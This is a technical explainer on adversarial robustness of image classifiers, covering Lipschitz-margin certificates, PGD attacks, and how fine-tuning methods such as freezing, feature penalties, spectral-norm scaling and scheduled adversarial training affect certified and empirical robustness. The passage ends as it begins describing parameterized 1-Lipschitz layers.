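# Does certified robustness survive fine-tuning in Lipschitz and orthogonal networks?

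## What a robustness certificate says and what fine-tuning changes

A robustness certificate gives a distance for a single prediction of a classifier, with a proof that no smaller change to the input can alter the predicted class. Most neural networks offer no such proof, but 1-Lipschitz networks provide one with almost no extra computation, because their designers limit in advance how much the network can amplify a change to its input. However, people usually fine-tune a trained network, meaning they train it further on their own data, and this changes the numbers from which the certificate is computed.

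The demand for proofs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. They found one for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered image was hard to tell from the original. In one set of altered photographs, every image was classified as an ostrich. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and they affect networks very differently from ordinary noise. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large caused every digit to be misclassified.

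The standard way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means computing how the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) responds to each weight, and then moving the weights so that the loss falls. PGD applies the same calculation to the image. The weights stay fixed, and each step moves every pixel value slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. If the accumulated change exceeds a set limit, the attacker trims it back to the limit, which is the "projection", and takes the next step:

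$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\ell$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the trimming. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale and let each pixel value change by at most 8 in total.

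They also used PGD for training. In adversarial training, the attack alters each batch of images before the network learns from it, so the weights come to minimize the worst loss the attack can find within the limit. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of images after 20 steps of PGD. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the attack only approximates the worst case, so adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the true worst loss. This training doesn't prove that the network is robust, so its robustness has to be tested with attacks.

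Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network, usually one trained on a large dataset, on a smaller dataset for a new task. The practitioner may update every weight. To save compute, they may instead freeze the backbone (the layers that compute features) and train only a new head (the final layer that turns features into class scores), or insert a few small trainable parts and freeze the rest. In each case, the optimizer lowers the loss on the new examples, and the ordinary procedure does nothing to protect robustness. Adversarially trained models often lose some robustness as a result. By contrast, the robustness of a 1-Lipschitz network follows from a theorem, so we can ask whether the theorem's conditions still hold after any update.

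### How far a network can stretch a change

Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and measure the Euclidean distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. With a constant of 3, two outputs can lie at most three times as far apart as the inputs did. A 1-Lipschitz function never increases the distance at all. Any number above the true constant is also a safe bound, which matters because the true one is usually out of reach. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) contains a proof that computing it is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method.

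A linear layer computes $Wx + b$, and $b$ cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. This factor is the largest singular value of $W$, also called its spectral norm. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5 doubles one coordinate and halves the other, so its spectral norm is 2. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

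For layers in sequence, the constants multiply. If $g$ runs first and $f$ second, applying the definition twice gives

$$\|f(g(x)) - f(g(x'))\| \le L_f\,\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L_f L_g\,\|x - x'\|.$$

A deep network can therefore have an enormous bound even when no single layer has a large one. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 793,000. The network's true constant may be far lower, and they warned that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small one rules them out. But a proof can only use an established bound, and 793,000 is too large to be useful. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks avoid the problem by keeping every layer's constant at 1 or below, most often by computing each weight matrix with a formula that can only produce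 matrices within this limit. The product then stays at or below 1 however many layers there are.

### The certificate and its proof

A classifier computes a score $F_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and predicts the class $y$ with the highest score. The margin $m(x)$ is that score minus the highest score of any other class. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the following. If the score function $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ under the Euclidean norm, the predicted class stays the same for every change $\delta$ to the input with

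$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. For any rival class $j$, let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which $\delta$ changes the scores of $y$ and $j$. These are two coordinates of the total change in the scores, so $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le L\|\delta\|$. The lead of $y$ over $j$ was at least $m(x)$, and it shrinks by at most $|a| + |b| \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$. This is less than $m(x)$, so $y$ still scores higher than $j$. Since $j$ could be any rival, $y$ is still the prediction.

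The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls and a rival's rises by the same amount. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that replaces $\sqrt{2}\,L$, for each rival class, with the backbone's Lipschitz constant times the length of the difference between the winning and rival classes' rows in the head's weight matrix. This bound is never looser than the one that uses the head's spectral norm, and it can be much tighter.

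Suppose $L = 1$ and the margin is 0.4. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the certified radius is $0.4/1.414 = 0.283$. Work on 1-Lipschitz networks usually reports results at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. This prediction is certified at that radius and, just barely, at the next common one, 72/255 (0.282), but not at 108/255 (0.424). These distances are small. A perturbation of size 36/255 can change one pixel value by 36 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, or each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by about 0.65 of a level.

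### What fine-tuning does to the fraction

The margin and the constant both depend on the weights, so fine-tuning can change both. The table below shows three hypothetical outcomes of fine-tuning for the prediction just described. It compares the radius that software would report if it still assumed $L = 1$ with the radius that the theorem guarantees.

| Outcome | Margin | L | Radius reported, assuming L = 1 | Radius proved |
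|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.4 | 1 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Constant holds, margin shrinks | 0.1 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Constant grows, margin holds | 0.4 | 3 | 0.283 | 0.094 |
| All scores triple | 1.2 | 3 | 0.849 | 0.283 |

The most worrying case is the last row, where the head's weights are three times as large. Every score triples, but the predictions stay the same and the network is exactly as robust as before. The outdated formula therefore gives a radius three times too large, and measuring accuracy would not reveal the error. Ordinary training tends to enlarge an unconstrained head because cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as the scores grow on examples the network already classifies correctly.

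Small drifts also compound across layers. If each of 20 layers moves from a Lipschitz constant of 1 to 1.05, the bound for the whole network becomes $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.65. A margin of 0.4 then certifies a radius of only 0.107, which no longer reaches 36/255. The network's true constant might be lower than 2.65, but a certificate can't use a lower value without a proof.

A large margin does not by itself guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues plot how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56 and a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

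### A true radius and a large enough one

Fine-tuning such a network raises the questions of whether the reported radius is still correct for the changed network, and whether it is still large enough to be useful on inputs the network classifies correctly. A certificate is valid if its radius is correct, however small. In the table, the radius of 0.071 is valid but too small to be useful at 36/255, while the much larger radius of 0.849 is incorrect.

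A certificate's validity after fine-tuning can be proved without test data. If $L$ still bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything between the input and the scores, the certificate holds at every possible input, including images from a new dataset. Its usefulness has to be measured, because it depends on the margins, and those depend on how well the network separates the new classes. Brau and colleagues note that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins can give certificates that are correct but close to zero. A freshly fine-tuned network may well be in that state, because even if its structure carries over in full, its margins on the old classes are a poor guide to its margins on the new ones.

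Even a large, valid radius shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies a harmless mole as a melanoma with a margin of 0.4 and $L = 1$, the certificate proves that it will make the same mistake on every image within a distance of 0.283. A classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly stable but useless.

For this reason researchers report certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a stated size. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results for a large 1-Lipschitz network trained partly on generated images. The network classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its CRA is 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. At 36/255, CRA therefore excludes the 7.3% of images that the network misclassifies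 and another 11% that it classifies correctly but with too small a radius. Accuracy alone or average radius alone would miss one of these groups.

### Why certified and measured figures are hard to compare

Adversarially trained models have no certified radius, so their developers report empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a particular attack. For a given network, norm and size of change, the true robust accuracy is at least the CRA, because an image without a certificate may still be robust, and at most the empirical accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed.

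*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested how much published evaluations overstate robust accuracy. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on 49 published models. In all but one case they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defense fell from 31.4% to zero, while the model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. A weak attack on a fine-tuned model can likewise make it look as though robustness survived when it did not.

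The certificates described here limit the Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs, while most adversarial training limits the change to each pixel value separately. *VanillaBench* (2026), which draws its models from the public robustness leaderboard RobustBench, lists 98 CIFAR-10 models for the per-pixel limit and 20 for a Euclidean one.

Converting between Euclidean and per-pixel limits is simple, but a Euclidean certificate of the usual size converts to a very small per-pixel limit. If each of $d$ values changes by $\varepsilon$, the Euclidean distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4. A per-pixel limit of 8/255 therefore allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, more than twelve times the usual certified radius of 36/255. A 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of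 about 2.46 for its Euclidean certificate to cover that whole region. A certificate of radius $r$ covers every per-pixel change up to $r/\sqrt{d}$, which for 36/255 is the 0.65 of a level mentioned earlier. The per-pixel region doesn't contain the usual certified region either, because changing a single value by 36 levels stays within the Euclidean limit but exceeds the per-pixel one.

The headline numbers are therefore easy to misread. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, which Brau and colleagues still cite as the record in 2026. Hu and colleagues certify 81.7%, but for far smaller changes, so the higher number does not mean their network is more robust. At 8/255 per pixel, 100% is not a sensible target, because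 Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, even to a human eye.

A fairer comparison uses the same norm for both methods. Among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the best kept 72.9% accuracy. Hu and colleagues' network has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a distance of 0.424. The adversarially trained model is about 17 points ahead, even though its result is six years older and was measured at a larger distance. Part of that gap is probably real, and part reflects robustness that the 1-Lipschitz network has but the certificate cannot prove. These two figures alone are not enough to determine the size of each part.

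## Fine-tuning an adversarially trained model

The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends on its learned weight values, and no formula keeps the weights near those values afterwards. Fine-tuning every weight on ordinary images can cut robust accuracy from a useful level to almost zero while accuracy on clean images rises. Several methods preserve part of the robustness, but none provides a certificate. Robust accuracy in these experiments is measured empirically, using attacks that limit the change to each pixel value unless stated otherwise.

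### Why the new loss lets robustness go

Cross-entropy on clean images depends only on the network's scores for those images, so two networks with the same scores have the same loss, even if one network's scores change much more steeply around the images. Adversarial training penalizes these steep changes, but cross-entropy fine-tuning on clean images does not.

This explains why robustness can drift. The usual explanation for why it tends to fall is that easily perturbed features often predict the label well. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) illustrates this with a toy model from earlier work. The label $y$ is either +1 or −1. The input has one feature that is strongly tied to the label and $d$ weak ones, each with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $\eta$ is small, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. But the average of all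 $d$ has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its sign matches the label 99% of the time once $\eta$ reaches $2.33/\sqrt{d}$.

With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ needs to be only 0.0233 for 99% accuracy. An attacker can reduce that accuracy to 1% by shifting every weak feature by 0.0466 against the label, which reverses the sign of the mean. Each shift is less than a twentieth of the feature's ordinary variation. A loss on clean data still favours this classifier because it is nearly always right on such data.

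Li and colleagues also try to derive from this model how the danger depends on the number of tuned parameters, and conclude that tuning more of them lets a network rely on even weaker features. The derivation doesn't work, because they count a second use of the same feature as independent evidence. In their model of full fine-tuning, the update doubles every weight, which can't change the sign of the sum. We therefore need experiments to find out how many weights one can safely tune.

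In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a common image network, to recognize car models. As ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss on clean photographs, the loss on attacked photographs rose.

Li and colleagues also provide the most detailed recent record of this process. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods, from updating all the weights to training only a new head, and attacked the models repeatedly during fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects in 256 categories, several methods brought clean accuracy to about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

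The starting model was a standard vision transformer that had never undergone adversarial training, and the attack could change each pixel value by only 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. The early rise in robust accuracy is weak evidence that fine-tuning improves robustness. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and the new parts of the network start from random values, so both figures have to climb at first. The evidence that fine-tuning brings in fragile features is the later fall in robust accuracy while clean accuracy holds or improves. Li and colleagues leave defended models to future work, so it is unknown how quickly an adversarially trained model would lose its robustness under the same seven methods.

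The fine-tuning method mattered. Each method's score reflects the combinations of clean and robust accuracy it passed through during training. BitFit, which updates only the bias terms, scored highest on the two CIFAR datasets. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, scored highest on the three harder datasets. Training only the head scored lowest on three of the five datasets. It leaves the backbone frozen, so the backbone can pass on only the robustness it already has.

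### Freezing a robust backbone

With an adversarially trained backbone, freezing works much better. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) were among the first to study this closely, in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. Their first experiment kept the dataset the same, using the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues and a similar one they trained for CIFAR-100. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random values, and retrained only those on clean images. They then measured the remaining robustness with a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255.

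Retraining the last block or two slightly increased robust accuracy, but retraining more blocks made it drop suddenly. The paper concluded that most of the robustness is in the earlier layers, which compute the features, and that a head trained on clean images can use it.

The next experiment transferred models to new classes. The adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model had 59.9% clean and 22.8% robust accuracy on its own task. With its backbone frozen and a new head trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, it reached 72.1% clean and 17.7% robust accuracy. An ordinary CIFAR-100 model reached 83.1% and 0% under the same procedure. Freezing the adversarially trained backbone therefore preserved some robustness, but clean accuracy was eleven points lower than with the ordinary model. Robust accuracy was also far below the roughly 46% achieved by adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10.

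Part of the loss comes from unfamiliar classes. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes and adversarially trained a model on one half. With this model as the backbone, a new head for the same 50 classes had 25.2% robust accuracy, while a new head for the other 50 had 15.9%.

A larger source dataset helps clean accuracy more than robustness. Training only a CIFAR-10 head on top of a robust model for ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, gave 88.3% clean accuracy and 22.7% robust accuracy against changes of up to 5/255. Adversarial training of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 gave 53.1% robust accuracy.

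Freezing the backbone works best when data is scarce. Shafahi and colleagues compared it with adversarial fine-tuning on subsets of CIFAR-100, starting both methods from the robust ImageNet model. With very few images per class, freezing gave higher clean and robust accuracy with about a third of the computation. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was the more robust method.

One of their side experiments shows that PGD can overstate robustness. They replaced the single-layer head with heads of up to five hidden layers and placed them on an ordinary ImageNet backbone, which should have had no robustness. Robust accuracy for the deepest head measured 6.6% with PGD. They suspected that the network fitted its training data so well that the cross-entropy loss had become almost flat, leaving PGD without a useful gradient. When they switched to the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose loss does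 not flatten this way, robust accuracy fell to 0%. The heads on the robust backbone stayed robust under both attacks.

### What a linear head inherits from its features

There is a theorem behind these results. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, considered a backbone $g$ with a linear head, so that the score of class $i$ is $f_i(x) = W_i \cdot g(x)$, where $W_i$ is the $i$-th row of the head's weight matrix. They proved that a change $\delta$ to the input cannot alter the prediction $y$ if, for every other class $j$,

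$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| < \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|W_y - W_j\|}.$$

The lead of $y$ over $j$ is $(W_y - W_j)\cdot g(x)$, so changing the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$ changes the lead by $(W_y - W_j)\cdot(g(x+\delta) - g(x))$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most $\|W_y - W_j\|$ times the distance the features moved. If that product is smaller than the lead, $y$ stays ahead of $j$. For example, if the lead is 3 and $\|W_y - W_j\|$ is 2, $y$ stays ahead of $j$ as long as the features move by less than 1.5.

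The result doesn't depend on how the backbone or the head was trained. If the backbone has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, a perturbation $\delta$ moves its features by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and the condition becomes the sharper certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues. We normally have no useful bound of this kind for an adversarially trained backbone, so we have to search for the perturbation that moves the features most. If the search misses it, the condition can appear to hold for an image when it doesn't.

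In tests with adversarially trained backbones, Nern and colleagues found that every image that met the condition also withstood the attack on its class, but so did many images that did not meet it. Features can move far in directions the head ignores, and the theorem does not account for this. When the backbone was trained on ImageNet and the new task was CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), almost no test image met the condition.

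A companion theorem bounds the average loss instead of individual predictions. For cross-entropy on a fixed set of images, it reads

$$\text{attacked loss} - \text{clean loss} \;\le\; 2\,\max_i \|W_i\| \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{\delta}\|g(x_k+\delta) - g(x_k)\|.$$

The first factors limit how sensitive the head is to changes in the features, and the average measures how far an attack can move those features. With a robust CIFAR-100 backbone and a CIFAR-10 head, the longest row had length 4.4 and the average feature shift was 0.98, so the right-hand side is about 8.6. The measured difference in loss was 0.74, so the bound held but was more than eleven times the measured value, too loose to predict it.

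Nern and colleagues also penalized large head weights, which cut the longest row to 2.1 and the measured difference in loss to 0.46. But the loss is a poor guide to robustness here. Shrinking every head weight by the same factor lowers the difference in loss but, like tripling the scores in the earlier example, doesn't change any prediction or the true robustness.

Freezing the backbone leaves its feature function unchanged, so every true bound on that function still holds. But adversarial training never provided a bound on the backbone's sensitivity, which is the most important quantity, and the attacks that measured it used images from the old task.

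### Penalizing changes to the features

A frozen backbone can't adapt, which is why it costs clean accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues therefore let all the layers train but added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the source model:

$$\text{loss} = \ell_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z_0(x)\|$$

Here $z(x)$ is the current feature vector, $z_0(x)$ is the source model's feature vector for the same image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained only the head for the first half of training and then all the weights, with the batch-normalization parameters held fixed. (Batch normalization rescales each channel of a layer's output using statistics gathered during training.) No step requires an attack, and the source features can be stored in advance. The following results are for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

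| Source model and method | Penalty λ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all layers trained | 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Robust, all layers trained | 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Robust, all layers trained | 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| Robust, all layers trained | 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Robust, all layers trained | 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% |
| Robust, all layers trained | 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
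| Robust, backbone frozen | none | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Ordinary, backbone frozen | none | 83.05% | 0.00% |

In the first row, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning, robustness vanishes. With the penalty at 0.005, the model gains more than seven points of clean accuracy over freezing and loses less than a tenth of a point of robust accuracy. But no setting in the table combines the clean accuracy of the first row with the robustness of the lower rows. Most of the robustness disappears as clean accuracy rises from 82% to 86%.

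The penalty can even improve a robust model on its original task. When Shafahi and colleagues continued training their robust CIFAR-100 model on clean CIFAR-100 images with a small penalty, clean accuracy rose from 59.9% to 61.7% and robust accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.4%.

The penalty directly controls only the feature vector at each clean training image. Two backbones can produce the same features for all of these images and still differ in how fast their features change between the images. The experiments suggest that this doesn't happen much when the penalty is strong, but the loss doesn't rule it out, and the penalty isn't applied to the images that the network will process in use.

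### Shrinking the tuned layers

*CARTL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) brought the Lipschitz constant into the fine-tuning of adversarially trained networks. Chen, Hu and colleagues first repeated the block-by-block experiment with a new task in place of the old one. Training only the head gave low clean accuracy, and so low robust accuracy too. Tuning the last few blocks raised both, but tuning more blocks after that lowered robust accuracy. When they tuned the last six blocks of a robust CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, they got 86.9% clean accuracy and 25.4% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. The feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues had left 4.7% robust accuracy at a similar clean accuracy, under a shorter attack. The networks differ slightly, but the gap is large.

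Chen and colleagues then made two changes. While adversarially training the source model, they added a term that pulls the features of each attacked image towards those of the original. During fine-tuning, they divided the weight matrix of every tuned layer by its spectral norm and multiplied it by a number $\beta$ of at most 1:

$$W_* = \beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

If each tuned layer multiplies differences by at most $\beta < 1$, any difference that leaves the frozen layers should shrink before it reaches the scores. The table shows clean and PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of tuned blocks, with $\beta = 0.4$.

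| Method | Last 4 blocks | Last 6 blocks | Last 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.2% / 25.2% | 86.9% / 25.4% | 90.8% / 18.5% |
| With divided weights | 83.7% / 26.3% | 86.9% / 28.0% | 90.9% / 30.0% |
| With divided weights and feature term | 85.5% / 28.5% | 87.8% / 30.9% | 91.3% / 29.3% |

The division helps most where plain fine-tuning does the most damage. With eight tuned blocks, it raises robust accuracy by more than eleven points without lowering clean accuracy. However, the benefit depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the natural setting for a 1-Lipschitz layer, the full method had only 17.6% robust accuracy with eight blocks, no better than plain fine-tuning.

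Chen and colleagues' method comes closer to the design of 1-Lipschitz networks than other work on adversarially trained models, but it doesn't produce a certificate. The frozen layers have no useful bound, so the product over all layers has none either. The tuned layers aren't properly bounded, because the method flattens each convolution kernel into a row of a matrix and uses the spectral norm of that matrix, which can be smaller than the factor by which the convolution stretches an image. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel of ones becomes a row with a spectral norm of 3. But on an image of constant brightness, the convolution adds nine equal values, which multiplies the brightness by 9 away from the edges. After division by 3, the layer still stretches this image by a factor of about 3.

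Batch normalization adds a further gap because it divides its input by a measured standard deviation, so it can scale a layer's output back up after the layer's weights have shrunk. It also affects measured robustness. When Chen and colleagues moved a robust CIFAR-10 model to photographs of house numbers, freezing the batch-normalization parameters (except the running statistics in the tuned layers) raised robust accuracy from 3.9% to 11.5%, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point.

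They also tested the feature penalty, which did badly. On transfer from CIFAR-100 to traffic signs, it reached 70.3% clean and 15.9% robust accuracy, compared with 80.4% and 30.3% for plain tuning of the last six blocks and 83.1% and 47.3% for the full method. These figures may understate what the penalty can do, since researchers don't always get the best results from a competing method. But the pattern held for all four additional pairs of datasets they tried.

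### Robustness from the architecture, and robustness on old tasks

If fine-tuning erases robustness by changing the weights, robustness that comes from the design of the network might survive better. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested a version of this idea using common image corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, but not adversarial attacks. They compared a Swin Transformer with ResNet-50 networks of similar size. The ResNets had learned to handle corruptions through altered training images, while the Swin Transformer had no such training.

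With frozen backbones, the specially trained networks kept much of their advantage. On object detection, noise lowered the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 36%, that of the best specially trained one by 16%, and that of the Swin Transformer by 18%. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the Swin Transformer was the most robust on detection and on segmentation, which labels every pixel. On CIFAR-10, the specially trained networks did no better than the ordinary ResNet-50. Yamada and Otani suggest that gradient updates can overwrite what training put into the weights but don't change the architecture. They compared only two architectures, and stability under blur and snow is a much weaker property than stability under attack. Still, their reasoning applies most strongly to a 1-Lipschitz network, because its bound is part of the architecture.

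Another approach keeps the weights from moving in harmful directions. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks and can't go back to the earlier data. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, found that robustness on the earlier tasks disappears quickly in this setting, and they proposed a way to protect it. Let $X^l$ hold the inputs that reach layer $l$ when the network processes images from an old task. If an update $\Delta W$ satisfies

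$$X^l\,\Delta W = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W = 0$$

in every layer, the first condition leaves the scores for those images unchanged. The second also leaves unchanged the gradient of the scores with respect to the image, which is the direction an attacker would follow. After each task, the method extracts the most important directions from both matrices and stores them. While learning the next task, it removes from every weight update the part that lies along the stored directions.

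On four sequences of ten tasks each, this method preserved robustness on the earlier tasks better than existing combinations of defences and continual learning, including under AutoAttack. The attacks were somewhat smaller than usual. Each stored direction also leaves less room for learning, and on the CIFAR-100 sequence clean accuracy was slightly below that of a method that stores only the first kind.

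The benefit is limited for someone who fine-tunes a model once for a new task, because the stored directions protect the old task. Robustness on the new task has to come from a defence applied while the model learns it. The protection is also approximate. To save computation, Ru and colleagues keep only the sum of the gradients over all pixels steady, which can stay at zero while one pixel's gradient goes to +10 and another's to −10. Even with exact gradients, the conditions would describe the network only at the stored images and for very small changes.

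### Adversarial training on the new data

The direct remedy is to attack the new images during fine-tuning, so that the loss again penalizes sensitivity. This is arguably the standard solution, because it trains for robustness on the new classes and lets every layer adapt. Its main drawbacks are lower clean accuracy and more computation, since each training step needs several extra passes to build the attack. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier method of this kind that raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%.

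Adversarial fine-tuning can also fail outright when the starting model has had no adversarial training, as is the case for most published models. Ngnawé and colleagues studied fine-tuning such models with full-strength attacks. At 4/255, some networks barely learned the new task. Accuracy stayed near zero for many epochs (passes through the training data) before rising, and the longer the delay, the worse the final result. To address this, the researchers propose epsilon-scheduling. They train on clean images for the first 12 of 50 epochs, increase the attack strength steadily until epoch 37, and use full strength for the rest.

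The table gives clean and attacked accuracy at 4/255 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on photographs of aircraft and cars.

| Starting model | Attack during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full strength throughout | 7.6% / 4.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Ordinary | Scheduled | 78.4% / 38.0% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| Adversarially trained | Full strength throughout | 78.3% / 62.0% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
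| Adversarially trained | Scheduled | 80.2% / 49.7% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

Only the ordinary model needs the schedule, which on aircraft turns it from a useless classifier into a good one. Fine-tuned at full attack strength without the schedule, the adversarially trained model has almost the same clean accuracy as the scheduled ordinary model and far higher robust accuracy, 24 points higher on aircraft. In these runs, robustness from pretraining clearly helped, provided that fine-tuning kept using attacks. The schedule reduced the adversarially trained model's robustness, perhaps because the first 12 epochs are ordinary fine-tuning, which does the damage described at the start of this section.

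*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a much larger comparison, found partly opposite results. It covers 40 pretrained backbones, two forms of adversarial training and three fine-tuning procedures on six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. It tested each configuration on clean images, on common corruptions and under three kinds of attack, for 7,200 measurements. Adversarially trained backbones took the top three places when only the head was trainable or when full fine-tuning lasted five epochs. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth, and a ConvNeXt with ordinary pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet ranked first.

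These results conflict less than they seem to. The ranking in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* combines clean accuracy, corruptions and several kinds of attack, whereas the table above shows a single attack of the kind used in training. Only five of the 40 backbones were adversarially pretrained, all on the smaller ImageNet, so the winner's advantage may come from its data. The extra training seems to matter a great deal. Averaged over all datasets and tests, the best configuration reached 66% accuracy after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, compared with about 43% for the best one that trained only a head. With enough data and computation, it's better to train the whole network on attacked images than to freeze it.

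Lei and colleagues try to preserve clean accuracy by combining networks. They adversarially fine-tune two public backbones, train a third on clean local images, and use the prediction from the more confident branch. On CIFAR-10, with backbones pretrained on ImageNet, clean accuracy averaged 93.2% across 11 pretraining methods, compared with 69.7% for the baseline. However, they defend against an easier kind of attack, in which the attacker builds the altered images from the public backbone and does not have the finished system. An attacker with full access could also target the confidence values.

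All of these figures depend on the attack used to measure them. Ngnawé and colleagues used ten steps of an improved PGD for their main results, and ran the stronger AutoAttack on only some of the Swin models. Neither adversarial fine-tuning nor the original adversarial training provides a proof of robustness, so a user who needs one would have to add it afterwards, by randomized smoothing or formal verification.

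## Building layers that satisfy the bound for every parameter value

In the methods of the previous section, the optimizer works directly on the weights, and nothing guarantees that robustness survives the changes. Most 1-Lipschitz networks separate the two. The optimizer changes a set of free parameters $\theta$, and a fixed map $\Phi$ turns them into the effective weight, which is the matrix that multiplies the layer's input:

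$$x \mapsto Wx + b, \qquad W = \Phi(\theta), \qquad \|\Phi(\theta)\| \le 1$$

This technique is called parameterization. At each training step the network computes $W$ from $\theta$, makes its predictions with $W$, and passes the gradient of the loss back through $\Phi$. The optimizer then updates $\theta$ as usual. The bias $b$ doesn't affect the bound, so it can take any value.

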